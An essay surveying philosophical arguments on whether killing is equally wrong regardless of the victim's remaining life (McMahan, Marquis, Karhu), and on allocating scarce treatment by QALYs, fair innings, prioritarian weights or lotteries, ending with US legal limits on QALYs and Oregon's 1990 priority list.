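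Few people think it is less wrong to kill someone who has little time left. Karhu, in *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*, quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who observes that most people consider the murder of "a depressive handicapped octogenarian misanthrope" as heinous as any other and deserving of the same punishment. McMahan (1995), in *Killing and Equality*, imagines two soldiers who enter a village and each wantonly shoot one person. One kills Young, who is 20, and the other kills Old, who is 90 and had at most a few months to live. The killings seem equally wrong, and McMahan notes that the law reflects this judgment. Killings also seem equally wrong when one victim is bright and cheerful and the other dull and depressive, although the first has a better future to lose.

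In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan called this belief the equal wrongness thesis. It applies only to wrongful killings of persons, individuals with a certain minimum of self-consciousness and rationality. If the victims are innocent and the killers' intentions are alike, the thesis implies that the victim's age, intelligence, temperament and prospects don't affect how wrong the killing is. Here, one killing is more wrong than another if it would take more to justify.

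### Marquis and the valuable future

*Why Abortion is Immoral* (Marquis, 1989) gives an influential defence of the premise that killing is wrong because of the victim's loss. Marquis assumes that killing adults like us is wrong and asks why. He concludes that it is wrong mainly because it takes from the victim all the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that would have made up her future. He argues that this explains why killing is among the worst of crimes, since perhaps no other crime takes so much from its victim. It also fits the way people dying of cancer or AIDS regard their own early deaths. Marquis rejects the explanation that killing brutalises the killer, because it does so only by accustoming him to something already hideous. He also rejects the explanation that killing causes friends to grieve, because it is wrong to kill hermits too.

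Marquis infers that abortion is nearly always seriously wrong because a normal fetus has a future like ours, and that killing an infant is wrong for the same reason. But in his view, killing incurably ill people who face only pain and despair, and who wish to die, takes nothing of value from them, though he allows that there may be other reasons to prohibit it.

Marquis can deny that murdering the old is a lesser wrong. He claims only that a valuable future is enough to make killing seriously wrong, and he accepts that killing nursing-home residents who lack one may be wrong on other grounds. But his case against abortion relies on the size of the loss. He argues that only the most compelling reasons could justify killing a fetus, because it loses at least as much as an adult. This naturally suggests that a smaller loss needs a weaker justification. The same reasoning would make abortion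 worse than murdering an adult, but Marquis puts the two in the same moral category. His remark about the worst crimes also holds only for victims with a good deal of life left, since blinding a 20-year-old may take more from her than murder takes from a man with a week to live.

### Is the belief in equal wrongness an illusion?

Anyone who thinks wrongness depends on harm could reply that we are judging the killers rather than the killings. If one thief steals an object worth $1,000 and another steals a worthless copy that he thinks is real, their characters are equally bad, though one theft does more harm. McMahan answers with a revised case in which one soldier enjoys shooting Young, while the other shoots Old with deep reluctance, to avoid his comrades' ridicule. The second soldier is clearly the better man, yet McMahan still finds the two killings equally wrong.

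Another possible explanation, that both killings are so terrible that we fail to notice the difference between them, undermines itself. If wrongness depended on harm, killing a man with a few weeks left would not be a terrible wrong, and the difference between the two killings would be too large to miss.

Another objection is that someone who could stop only one of the soldiers should save Young, which suggests that killing Young is the worse wrong. McMahan replies that the main reason to prevent wrongdoing is to prevent its consequences. Suppose we can stop either a terrorist bomb that would kill fifty people or an accidental gas explosion that would kill fifty others and slightly injure a few more. It seems reasonable to stop the gas explosion, even though an accident wrongs nobody.

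### Harming and wronging

If the belief is not an illusion, something other than the size of the loss must make killing Old so wrong. McMahan distinguishes the value of a life from the worth of the individual who lives it. The value of a life is how good it is for the person living it, which varies with luck, health and time. Worth depends on what kind of being someone is and does not decline with age. Killing Old does him little harm, because his remaining life has little value for him, but it wrongs him as gravely as any killing could. Similarly, a clerk who reads a neighbour's medical file for amusement wrongs her even if she never suffers for it.

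McMahan's account of killing has two parts, divided by a level of psychological capacity that he calls the threshold of respect. Below it are most or all animals. How wrong it is to kill them depends on the strength of their interest in living, which is weaker if they have little psychological connection to their own futures. Above it are persons, and killing a person violates a requirement to respect her worth. McMahan stipulates that worth stops rising at the threshold, because otherwise it would be worse to murder clever people than dull ones. The account combines two simpler views, one based only on harm and one on a worth that keeps rising with capacity, and avoids a fault in each:

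| Which killing is worse? | Harm only | Worth that rises with capacity | McMahan's two-part account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young or Old | Young | Equal | Equal |
| A bright person or a dull one | Bright | Bright | Equal |
| A young dog or a decrepit one | Young dog | Equal | Young dog |

The killings in the first row can be equally wrong only if their wrongness depends on respect and not at all on harm. If both counted, killing Young would be worse, because it violates respect just as much and does more harm. But harm does count when the injury is not fatal. A soldier who inflicts an hour of agony on a villager does something worse than one who inflicts ten minutes of moderate pain, though both treat their victims with disrespect. McMahan admits that he cannot explain why killing would be different. He suggests that destroying a person against her will may be so complete a violation that nothing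 else affects how wrong it is.

### What does equal worth rest on?

McMahan later expressed serious doubts about the thesis. In *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008), he says that his book neither endorsed nor challenged it but only assumed it for the sake of argument, and he lists seven problems that he considers quite powerful. Several arise because rationality, self-consciousness and autonomy come in degrees, while equality does not. If having enough of these capacities puts someone above the threshold, it is hard to see why having more should make no difference.

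It is also hard to say where the threshold falls. A threshold low enough to include very young children should include chimpanzees too, while one high enough to exclude every animal also excludes young children and some adults with severe cognitive disabilities. McMahan places any child who understands that she has a future, and can act for reasons, above the threshold, which leaves newborns below it.

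Someone who adopts the two-part account to explain why murdering the old is so wrong must accept a weaker objection to murdering a newborn. This is a serious drawback, because many people would think it as bad for a soldier to kill a newborn as to kill an adult, or worse. In his 1995 paper, McMahan was inclined to treat that reaction as an illusion produced by the helplessness of babies. He argued that the case against infanticide is still weighty, because an infant loses almost a whole human life and the effects on others are normally grave. But his own theory steeply discounts the infant's loss, and an unwanted baby may have nobody to mourn her.

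In *Permissible Killing and the Irrelevance of Being Human*, the philosopher Kumar tries to avoid this by defending the relevance of species. On one reading of his view, all human beings share a nature directed towards rational self-government, even if some never achieve it. McMahan replies that a human fetus might lack the genes needed to build a brain capable of reason, and then nothing in its nature would direct it towards rationality. He also doubts that such a tendency matters much. He thinks that if a gene therapy gave a kitten the potential to become rational, killing it just after the treatment would be no worse than killing it just before.

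Children develop gradually, so it is implausible that any child acquires full moral equality overnight. McMahan therefore considers adding a middle tier, in which protection against being sacrificed for others strengthens as a child's capacities develop, until the last step to equality is small. This makes childhood easier to explain, but it leaves open why further differences in capacity among adults should not matter. If they did, it would be worse to murder people with greater capacities, which McMahan finds deeply counterintuitive. He concludes that our commitment to equality seems to rest on "distressingly insecure foundations".

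### Why may years left count in a rescue?

In one thought experiment, a runaway train will kill hundreds of people unless someone diverts it onto one of two branch lines. Young is trapped on one and Old on the other. Many people would divert the train towards Old because he has less to lose. Others think that equality requires tossing a coin. If we may choose which of the two to kill by how many years each has left, it is puzzling that years left make no difference to how wrong a murder is.

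In 1995, McMahan answered that harm becomes irrelevant only when a killing is wrong all things considered. The danger to the hundreds makes it permissible to kill one person, and choosing the one who would lose least adds no disrespect. This also suggests why someone can consider years left when choosing between patients without believing that murdering an old person is a lesser crime. By 2008, though, he had listed the puzzle among his seven problems. His earlier answer covered when harm matters, but he hadn't explained why it should stop mattering once a killing is wrong.

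But inferring the wrongness of murder from whom we should rescue also has awkward results. McMahan asked his students whether to save a virtuous person or an unrepentant murderer of the same age who has served his sentence and is no longer dangerous. They all chose the virtuous person. If whatever counts in a rescue also counts in judging a murder, then it is worse to murder a virtuous person than an unrepentant murderer. McMahan finds this less implausible than the idea that the wrongness of killing depends on the victim's interest in living, but still offensive to egalitarian beliefs. Anyone who rejects it has a reason to treat whom to rescue and how wrong a murder is as separate questions.

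### The argument from unconsciousness

Karhu argues that wrongness does vary with the life lost. His argument develops one by the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and compares killing people with knocking them unconscious:

1. Killing someone who has a month to live is as wrong as knocking her unconscious for that month, until she dies of something else.
2. Knocking someone unconscious for the last month of her life is as wrong as knocking her unconscious for a month in the middle of it.
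3. If the equal wrongness thesis is true, killing someone who has a month to live is as wrong as killing someone who has fifty good years ahead.

Together, these claims imply that drugging someone for a month in mid-life is as wrong as killing someone with fifty good years left. That is absurd, so Karhu rejects the thesis.

He supports the first premise by comparing two ways of permanently ending someone's conscious life. An attacker could destroy the parts of the victim's brain that hold her memories and personality, or destroy a small network in her brainstem, which would leave her memories stored but permanently unusable. Arguably only the first attack ends her existence, yet it is hard to believe that it is worse than the second.

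For the second premise, Karhu imagines three men who will each live for 1,000 months. Dylan has lived for 999, and the twins Calvin and Caleb for 500. Someone slips Dylan a drug that immediately knocks him out for a month. Calvin gets a drug that will do the same in the last month of his life. These acts seem equally wrong, since each man loses his final month. Caleb gets the same drug as Dylan and loses the coming month. Drugging Caleb seems as wrong as drugging Calvin, since each twin loses one month and keeps all the others. So it makes no difference to how wrong the act is whether the lost month is the last.

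Daniel Cohen and Morgan Luck defended equal wrongness by proposing that the wrongness of knocking people out depends on the proportion of their remaining conscious life that they lose. Someone who loses her last month loses everything she had left, just as a murder victim does. Karhu replies with an example of two alien species, one that lives for two years and one that lives for a thousand. On Cohen and Luck's proposal, knocking out a member of either species for its final year is equally wrong, although one loses half its conscious life and the other a thousandth.

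Even without the thesis he attacks, Karhu's premises imply that murdering a patient with a month to live is no worse than drugging a healthy person for a month. Most people would surely think it far worse. One compromise counts both disrespect and harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the violation of respect counts for 100 and each lost year for 1. Murdering the 20-year-old who would have lived to 90 then comes to 170, and murdering the 85-year-old to 105. This gives up strict equality but keeps the murder of the dying among the gravest wrongs. A defender of the compromise must still explain what grounds respect, and must reject one of Karhu's premises. If she rejects the second because ending someone's conscious life is special, she must explain why the drug given to Calvin, which will deprive him of one month, more than forty years from now, is anything like murder.

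### Equal punishment without equal wrongness

*More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right* observes that a more serious wrong can deserve more punishment. So if murdering Old is a lesser wrong, punishing the two soldiers alike needs some other justification. One is that killers seldom know how long their victims have left, so two murderers may be equally culpable even if one does far more harm. Another is that courts would struggle to measure the loss. Trisel (2007), in *What is a Premature Death?*, points out that if tuberculosis had not killed Keats, pneumonia might have done so two years later. Lighter sentences for killing the frail would also weaken the law's protection of people who depend on carers and relatives, some of whom stand to inherit from them.

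These are good reasons for equal sentences, but they do not explain why killing Young and killing Old seem equally wrong to someone who knows how long each had left and does not have to decide a sentence.

The dispute also affects when killing can be justified. In 2006, as Karhu recounts, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against legislation that would have allowed hijacked airliners to be shot down to stop terrorists from using them as weapons. The passengers on such a plane would almost certainly die soon anyway, but the court held that the constitution protects human life equally however long it will last. If the equal wrongness thesis is true, the passengers' short remaining time does nothing to justify killing them. If killing is less wrong when the victim loses less life, their short remaining time makes shooting down the plane considerably easier to justify.

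## Should scarce treatment go to whoever would gain the most healthy years?

When a hospital has one donated liver and two patients who will die without it, the doctors have to decide whom to save. Even if all murders are equally wrong, that doesn't settle the choice, because giving the liver to one patient isn't murdering the other. The deprivation account suggests saving the patient who would lose more by dying. If QALYs measure that loss, the liver should go to whoever would gain more of them.

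The four patients in the table need the same treatment at the same price, and each will die tonight without it. The health weight for paraplegia is an illustrative figure from *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities* (John, Millum and Wasserman, 2016). The other numbers are invented.

| Patient | Years gained | Health weight | QALYs gained |
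|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, 30 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Sean, 30, from a district where people die eight years younger | 42 | 1 | 42 |
| Ines, 30, who is paraplegic | 50 | 0.55 | 27.5 |
| Walter, 70 | 15 | 1 | 15 |

Nora ranks first because she is younger than Walter, can walk, and comes from a place with a higher life expectancy than Sean's district. Counting QALYs similarly favors any group that outlives another. Women live longer than men in almost every country, so a doctor who counts QALYs will tend to put a woman before a man of the same age.

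Disability can lower a patient's priority in two ways. It can shorten life, and it can carry a weight that makes each year count for less. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* calls the first effect quantitative and the second qualitative. If paraplegia also took ten years off Ines's life, she would gain only 40 × 0.55 = 22 QALYs.

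### The rest of our lives

The British philosopher John Harris, in *The Value of Life* (1985), argued that life expectancy should not decide who gets treated. He held that everyone who wants to go on living values the rest of their life equally, however long it is. A woman with six months left may find them as precious as a teenager finds sixty years, because they are all the time she has. For Harris, ending someone's life is wrong because it thwarts their wish to go on living, so two people whose wish to live is equally strong suffer the same injustice when their lives are cut short. He imagined a fire in a lecture theatre full of students aged 17 to 55, and thought it would be unfair for the rescuers to save the youngest first.

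Harris (1987), in *QALYfying the value of life*, did not object to using QALYs to choose between treatments for a single patient. Someone who would rather have one healthy year than three years of severe discomfort should get the treatment that gives her the healthy year. But preferring this for herself does not commit her to agreeing that she should die, rather than live three years in severe discomfort, so that a stranger can have one healthy year.

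Harris argued that a state owes its citizens equal concern and respect, and that it fails to show this if it saves some of them over others because they are healthier or will live longer. He thought this was as unwarranted as choosing by race or gender. He also compared health care with criminal justice, where counting QALYs would give an old defendant a weaker claim to a jury trial than a young one, because the old defendant has fewer years of freedom to lose.

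Harris's article appeared with a reply from the economist Alan Williams, who held that a given improvement in health has the same value whoever gets it. Williams also held that everyone has a responsibility to discriminate where necessary so that limited resources do the most good. Harris doubted that resources were as limited as Williams assumed, since a government could take money from other budgets, such as defence, before it let patients die. Holm (2024) objects in *The Contested Value of Life* that poor countries cannot do this, and that other public spending, such as on schools, also meets important claims. More money also would not produce more livers, because there are too few donors.

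One of Harris's own examples is a bigger problem for him. Two patients will die immediately without dialysis, but only one can be treated. With treatment, one would live for six months and the other for ten years. Harris conceded that many people would choose the patient with ten years, and that such cases were an embarrassment for his argument. He still concluded that each person's desire to live deserves the same respect, however long they can expect to live.

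### Equal people and unequal benefits

Chappell (2015), in *Against "Saving Lives"*, replies that Harris confuses the worth of a person with the worth of an extension to that person's life. McMahan similarly distinguished an individual's worth from the value of her life. Nora and Walter can have equal worth even though fifty more years would benefit Nora more than fifteen would benefit Walter.

Chappell supports this with an example from Ronald Dworkin that Harris himself quotes with approval. A parent has two children and one dose of a drug. One child is dying of a disease that is only making the other uncomfortable. Tossing a coin would not show equal concern for the children, because one has so much more at stake. Chappell argues that the same reasoning applies when both patients are dying but one would gain far more time. Treating one extra year for one person as equal to twenty for another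 gives the first person's interests much more weight. Some critics of the QALY say that a disabled patient loses everything by dying, just as anyone else does. Chappell answers that losing everything can be a greater loss for one person than for another.

This seems right, since a doctor can save Nora without thinking that Walter matters less. Harris could still insist that a claim to treatment depends on how much the patient wants to live, not on how much she would gain. But the strength of a desire is a poor guide to what someone stands to lose. If claims depended on it, a patient who had calmly accepted dying would have a weaker claim than a frightened one with the same prospects.

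Chappell's distinction does not show that QALYs measure benefits accurately, and he leaves open whether they exaggerate the harm of some disabilities. Davies notes in *Bursting Bubbles?* that the members of the public whose answers set the weights typically have to imagine having a condition. People who have never lived with a disability may misjudge it badly. John and colleagues point out that people adjust their goals to new circumstances, often more than they expected, and agree with critics that the standard ratings of life with most disabilities are far too low.

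If people with paraplegia rated a year of their own lives at 0.95, Ines would gain 47.5 QALYs instead of 27.5. That would shrink her disadvantage, but she would still rank behind Nora. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes goes further and argues that physical disability is a mere difference, like sex or sexual orientation, which can make life harder without making it worse overall. John and colleagues find this plausible for deafness in a society that includes deaf people, but not for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually destroys a person's ability to move and causes an early death.

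### Double jeopardy

Harris argues that QALYs expose disabled patients to double jeopardy even if the ratings are accurate. In his example, treatment would save an accident victim but leave him paraplegic, while another patient would gain about five years of perfect health and then die. If the accident victim would gain fewer QALYs, he loses his life because of an injury that has already made it worse. At a weight of 0.55, he would gain fewer only if he had about nine years or less to live, but a patient like Nora would have priority over him even if he had fifty years.

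Chappell replies that QALYs count how much a patient would gain from treatment, regardless of her condition beforehand. Counting QALYs can favour disabled people, for instance by putting cheap cataract surgery ahead of expensive treatment that extends the lives of terminally ill patients who have no disability. A disabled patient ranks low only if she would still be in poor health after treatment. In that case, Chappell says, we should be outraged at the world's unfairness, not at the policy. This reply answers the charge that QALYs penalise people for past misfortune. But those who make the charge may think past misfortune should strengthen a patient's claim, and they would then object to QALYs for ignoring it.

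Peter Singer and three colleagues defended QALYs by asking what rule self-interested people would choose if they did not know whether they would be disabled. John and colleagues test this argument on two 40-year-olds who would each live another forty years with treatment. One has a health weight of 1 throughout life and the other 0.55. Under a rule of saving the healthy patient, the two lives contain 80 and 22 QALYs, an average of 51, while under a rule of saving the disabled patient they contain 40 and 44, an average of 42.

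Someone who wants the highest average will vote to save the healthy patient. A more cautious person might vote to save the disabled patient, because her worst possible life would then contain 40 QALYs instead of 22. The thought experiment therefore supports QALYs only for people who already accept that gains and losses should simply be averaged. Harris (1995), in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance*, maintained that any measure combining life expectancy with quality of life remains open to his charge.

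### What if disability carried no weight?

An obvious remedy is to count every year of life as 1, whatever the patient's health. The health researcher Peter Ubel and his colleagues saw that this leads to a trap. John and colleagues illustrate it with two patients who need a liver, Valentina and Deepak, who would each live for twenty years with a transplant. Deepak is also paraplegic, so he would gain 11 QALYs and she would gain 20. Counting each of his years as 1 makes their claims equal, but then curing his paraplegia would add no QALYs. The same weight determines how much a paraplegic patient gains by surviving and how much he would gain from a cure, so raising the gain from survival lowers the gain from a cure.

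In *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, Beckstead and Ord argue that every way of setting priorities faces a problem of this kind. In their example, Alice and Beth are 20 and have caught a disease that will soon kill them. A clinic can treat only one of them, and has three options.

| | Option X | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 45 years, blind | Dies | Dies |
| Beth | Dies | 60 years, blind | 35 years, full health |

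We should choose Y over X, because 60 years for Beth is a larger benefit than 45 for Alice. We should choose Z over Y, because Beth would rather have 35 years with her sight than 60 without it, and the choice makes no difference to Alice. But if we then choose Z over X, we turn Alice away for Beth, who would gain ten fewer years, only because Alice would be blind. Anyone who refuses to do that must choose X over Z, which produces a circular ranking like the one Campbell found in the priority for young adults.

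One way to accept the circle is to award the treatment to whoever could gain the most years and then let her choose how to be treated. Beth would qualify because of Y and then pick Z. Beckstead and Ord imagine a doctor who is about to inject her with Z when the vial of Y breaks. Only X and Z are left, so he must treat Alice instead, although nobody was going to use Y. They conclude that discrimination may be easier to accept than this result, which makes the QALY seem more defensible than its critics allow.

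Davies answers that refusing to discriminate does not cause the circle, because a clinic that uses QALYs can fall into it too. Suppose the clinic can give Chris 60 years blind, or give Don either 55 years blind or 35 in full health. If a blind year counts as 0.5, these come to 30, 27.5 and 35 QALYs. The clinic prefers Chris's 60 years to Don's 55, and Don's 35 healthy years to Chris's 60. But Don would rather have the 55 blind years than the 35 healthy ones, and if the clinic respects his choice, its preferences form a circle. The conflict is between a patient's own view of what is best for him and an official measure, and it can arise with any such measure. Davies's example removes a special advantage that Beckstead and Ord claimed for QALYs, but anyone who gives disability no weight still has to explain why cures are worth having.

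Ubel and his colleagues proposed separating decisions about saving lives from decisions about cures, so that a health service would count all lives equally when saving them and still pay for cures. John and colleagues object that this makes the value of a cure depend on whether the same treatment also saves the patient's life. Suppose one treatment would both save a patient's life and cure her disability, while two other treatments would each do one of these. Under the proposal, the health service would pay more for the two treatments than for the one, although the patient would end up in the same condition.

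The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses the value of treatments, has adopted a similar compromise. Its measure, the equal value of life years gained (evLY), weights every added year at 0.851, the average health of the US population. For a treatment that does not lengthen life, such as a cure for blindness, the evLY and the QALY give the same result, so the cure still counts as a benefit. Nora and Ines would each gain 50 × 0.851 = 42.6 evLYs, while Sean would gain 35.7 and Walter 12.8. The measure removes Ines's disadvantage but not Sean's or Walter's.

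The evLY also does not account for the quality of the added years. Two cancer drugs that extend life equally score the same even if one leaves patients constantly sick. The institute presents QALYs alongside evLYs so that readers can see where the two differ.

### Fair innings and complete lives

QALYs and evLYs don't account for how much life a patient has already had. Suppose a treatment would give five more years to a 25-year-old man with an incurable illness, or ten more to a healthy woman of 75. Counting the years gained puts the woman first, but the fair innings view puts the man first because she has already had a normal span of life and he never will.

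Harris took seventy years as a fair innings but saw that the argument was hard to limit to that threshold. If a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old need the same dialysis machine, they should have an equal chance because both are under seventy. But the 30-year-old can argue that forty years looks like a good innings to her, and that fairness should give her the chance to live as long. The same argument applies to any difference in age, so a claim to seventy years becomes a rule that the younger patient always gets priority.

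One reply is that people normally need seventy years for a full life, just as most people might need seven minutes to run a mile. A runner stopped after four minutes has not had a fairer chance to finish than one stopped after three. Harris thought this argument had some force, but he also thought people value the distance they cover. He settled on a loose rule that gives patients who clearly are not in or near old age priority over those who clearly are, and gives everyone else an equal chance. Holm reports that Harris later rejected fair innings altogether and held that age should make no difference.

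Williams (1997), in *Intergenerational Equity*, described the feeling that anyone who fails to reach a normal span of health has been cheated, while anyone who exceeds it is "living on borrowed time". *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) reports that he also suggested ranking patients by how far short of a normal span they would fall without help. This ranking accepts the 30-year-old's argument. It also stops Sean's life expectancy from counting against him, since he and Nora would both die at 30 without treatment.

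Persad and colleagues propose the complete lives system, which favours the young but gives people aged roughly 15 to 40 the best chance of treatment. It doesn't put babies first, as ranking by shortfall alone would, because they find the death of a 20-year-old woman worse than that of a two-month-old girl. They argue that adolescents have already received years of care and education, which will be wasted if they die, and can form long-term plans that need a complete life to fulfil. The system also considers how long patients will live if treated and how many people can be saved, and uses lotteries when candidates are roughly equal. In a public health emergency, it gives priority to people whose work will save others, such as those who make vaccines.

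Persad and colleagues deny that this is ageism. They argue that everyone who is 65 was once 25 and had the same priority then, whereas a rule that favours one race always favours the same people. That defence is less convincing for children than for the old, because a child who dies at six will never reach the favoured ages. Taken literally, the age range puts a man of 38 ahead of a girl of six, though he has lived more than six times as long. Millum holds that a normal five-year-old already has the capacities that make death worst for its victim, which suggests that the priority should start much earlier.

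### Extra weight for people with worse lives

Being young is only one way a patient can have had less than others. John and colleagues propose that a benefit should count for more the worse the recipient's life would be as a whole, a view known as prioritarianism. In their example, Cecile and Roberto are both 40 and would each live another 40 years if treated. Cecile has always been in full health, while Roberto was born with a disease that makes each year of his life count as 0.5 QALYs. Treating Cecile would leave her with a lifetime total of 80 QALYs and him with 20, while treating Roberto would leave each of them with 40.

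John and colleagues think a moderate prioritarian would probably treat Roberto, even though that produces 20 QALYs and treating Cecile would produce 40. This requires fairly strong priority, because each QALY Roberto gains must count for more than twice as much as each of Cecile's. They do not want the priority to be absolute. If Roberto would live only four more years, gaining 2 QALYs, they would treat Cecile.

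This is a better answer to double jeopardy than Chappell's for someone with a lifelong disability, because her past disadvantage now strengthens her claim. But it does little for people who have just become disabled. Harris's accident victim may have had an excellent life until the crash, so he has no past disadvantage to offset the poorer future he stands to gain. John and colleagues accept this consequence. They consider it no different from preferring to save someone whose injuries will heal over someone whose injuries will cause terrible suffering.

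### Coins and weighted lotteries

A hospital can also decline to rank its patients. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagined having a drug that could save either five people, who need a fifth of it each, or one man, David, who needs all of it. He would toss a coin, because giving each of the six the same chance best expresses equal concern for them. If David were a friend, Taurek added, he might well give him the whole drug, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to prevent the greater loss. Most of the debate about this example concerns whether to save the greater number, but the case for a coin also applies to two patients who need the same heart, since a toss gives each an equal chance of getting it.

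Persad and colleagues add practical reasons for lotteries. Lotteries are quick and hard to corrupt, require little information about patients, and stop small differences from deciding who lives. But Persad and colleagues think it wrong to choose at random between someone who would gain forty years and someone who would gain four months, and most people would surely agree.

A weighted lottery is a natural compromise. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, denies that we have to choose between counting numbers and valuing people's chances, and the same could be true of years. If Nora's and Walter's chances of treatment were proportional to the QALYs they would gain, Nora would have a 77 per cent chance and Walter 23 per cent. On average, this lottery would produce 42 QALYs, compared with 50 for always treating Nora and 32.5 for tossing a coin. The hospital would give up an average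 of 8 QALYs per decision so that Walter had some chance.

Whether that is worth it depends on whether a chance has value for a patient who loses the draw. Beckstead and Ord doubt that lotteries make sense outside a single hospital, since a government would hardly draw lots to decide which medical research to fund. They also show that weighting the chances does not avoid the circle in the case of Alice and Beth. If a larger benefit, a reasonable preference and a refusal to discriminate must each give an option a better chance, then Y should have a better chance than X, Z than Y, and X than Z.

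### Three patients and one dose

These views lead to different choices when a hospital has one dose of a drug and three patients who will die tonight without it. One of them, Hugo, has had an illness since birth that the drug will not cure.

| | Age | QALYs so far | Years gained | Health weight | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 66 | 66 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Hugo | 45 | 18 | 30 | 0.4 | 12 |
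| Kim | 22 | 22 | 12 | 1 | 12 |

A doctor who counts QALYs treats Vera. One who values all added years equally treats Hugo, who gains the most time. Under Harris's early version of fair innings, the doctor passes over Vera because she is close to old age, and flips a coin between Hugo and Kim. If the doctor ranks patients by how far they would fall short of seventy years, Kim comes first.

Prioritarians rank Hugo above Kim because he would gain as much as she would and has had a worse life. They also rank him above Vera if they count each QALY he gains as worth more than 1.67 of hers. An equal lottery gives each patient a one-in-three chance, while a lottery weighted by QALYs gained gives Vera about 45 per cent and Hugo and Kim about 27 per cent each.

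The complete lives system's recommendation is less clear. Kim is in the favoured age range but would die at 34, while Hugo is just outside it and would live to 75. Persad and colleagues call their system a framework, not an algorithm, so it has no weights for settling such a conflict. That makes it flexible, but two hospitals could follow it faithfully and save different people.

### Legal limits on QALYs in the United States

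American law restricts some of these comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Health Care Rationing* traces the US debate to the 1990 Americans with Disabilities Act, which prohibited discrimination on the basis of disability, and to Oregon's 1992 proposal to ration care partly by quality of life under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. According to Beckstead and Ord, Oregon's attempts to use QALYs failed on anti-discrimination grounds.

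PIPC's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act* (2025), a briefing from an advocacy group opposed to the QALY, cites existing protections in the Affordable Care Act and the Inflation Reduction Act against misuse of the QALY in Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65. The Inflation Reduction Act bars the agency that runs Medicare from evaluating medicines in a way that places a lower value on extending the lives of elderly, disabled or terminally ill people than on extending other people's lives.

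The effect of this rule depends on which life extensions we compare. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* interprets it as requiring that the same increase in survival count for at least as much in an older or disabled group as in a younger or healthier one. The evLY meets this requirement because five added years count the same at 80 as at 20. But the evLY would not satisfy Harris, because a drug that gives Nora fifty years still scores higher than one that gives Walter fifteen.

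Opponents of the QALY want to extend the restrictions to Medicaid and all other federal health programmes. In February 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to do this by 211 votes to 208, as Ripon Advance reported in *House advances GOP-led Protecting Care for All Patients Act*, but it did not become law. Its supporters introduced another bill, the *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025*, on 10 June 2025. It was referred to two House committees that day, and in June 2026 the legislative tracker Congress Docket showed no further action. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by the start of January 2027.

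## Are many short extensions of life worth as much as one long one?

If life-years simply add up, many short extensions are worth as much as one long one. An extra month for each of 120 people is worth the same as ten extra years for one person. If a hospital that maximised life-years had to choose between them, and a 121st patient could also gain a month, it would have to let the one person die.

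Quality weights make the problem worse because they put treatments that save nobody's life on the same scale as treatments that do. Suppose an operation saves a woman's life and gives her forty more years in full health, a gain of 40 QALYs. A cream clears up a mild rash that would otherwise lower a patient's health weight by 0.01 for a year, so each tube gains 0.01 QALYs. By this measure, 4,000 tubes do as much good as the operation. If the operation costs $40,000, or $1,000 per QALY, and a tube costs $5, or $500 per QALY, a fund that ranks treatments by cost per QALY will buy the cream first.

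The deprivation account doesn't commit anyone to this, since adding different people's losses together takes the further premise of aggregation.

### Oregon's first list

In 1990 the US state of Oregon published a ranking of medical treatments computed in much this way. Three years earlier the state had stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, and a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia had died without a bone marrow transplant (Bodenheimer 1997, *The Oregon Health Plan*). John Kitzhaber, an emergency physician who was president of the state senate, wanted to extend Medicaid to everyone below the poverty line and to pay for it by dropping the least valuable treatments. A commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would decide how far down the list to fund.

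Haas and Hall's *The Oregon Plan*, an Australian review from the early 1990s, describes the calculation. The commission paired conditions with treatments. For each pair, it used published research and 54 panels of health care providers to estimate how likely patients were to end up in various states of health, with the treatment and without it. A telephone survey of 1,000 residents supplied weights for those states. The commission then ranked the pairs by this figure, lowest first:

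> cost of treatment ÷ (improvement in health weight × years the improvement lasts)

The physician David Hadorn published some of the inputs in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991). Two of them explain the ranking that became notorious:

| | Gain in health weight | Years it lasts | QALYs gained | Cost | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | 0.08 | 4 | 0.32 | $38.10 | $119 |
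| Removing an inflamed appendix | 0.97 | 48 | 46.56 | $5,744 | $123 |

Appendicitis can kill, and the operation gains about 145 times as many QALYs as a tooth cap, which gains 0.32. But the price of one operation would cap 150 teeth, for a total gain of 48 QALYs, so tooth caps ranked slightly higher. Perry and Hotze (2011), in *Oregon’s Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*, note that Oregon might have ended up paying for caps and not for emergency appendix surgery. DiPrete and Coffman, in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, give another example from their time working on the plan: treatment for teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. CancerNetwork's *Oregon Implements Plan Using Prioritized List Medical Services* reports that the computer had ranked nappy rash as a top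 health concern, and that the commission's chairman, an accountant, called the list "disastrous".

Some of this was due to bad data. The chairman had expected a quick computerised exercise but found that most of the necessary figures did not exist. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared the list with published estimates of cost-effectiveness and found a rank correlation of −0.08, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. So the 1990 list was hardly a fair trial of ranking by cost per QALY. People also misread it. As Haas and Hall point out, a high place meant that another dollar spent there would buy more health, not that the treatment saved more lives than those below it.

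Better data would not have removed the whole problem, though. The figures for the tooth and the appendix look roughly sensible, and they still rank the two treatments next to each other. The health weights and the years were supposed to measure how important a treatment was, and they did give the appendix operation a vastly larger benefit. So DiPrete and Coffman aren't quite right to conclude that the formula could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it. The two treatments ranked together because, under the formula, 150 small benefits to other people could make up the difference.

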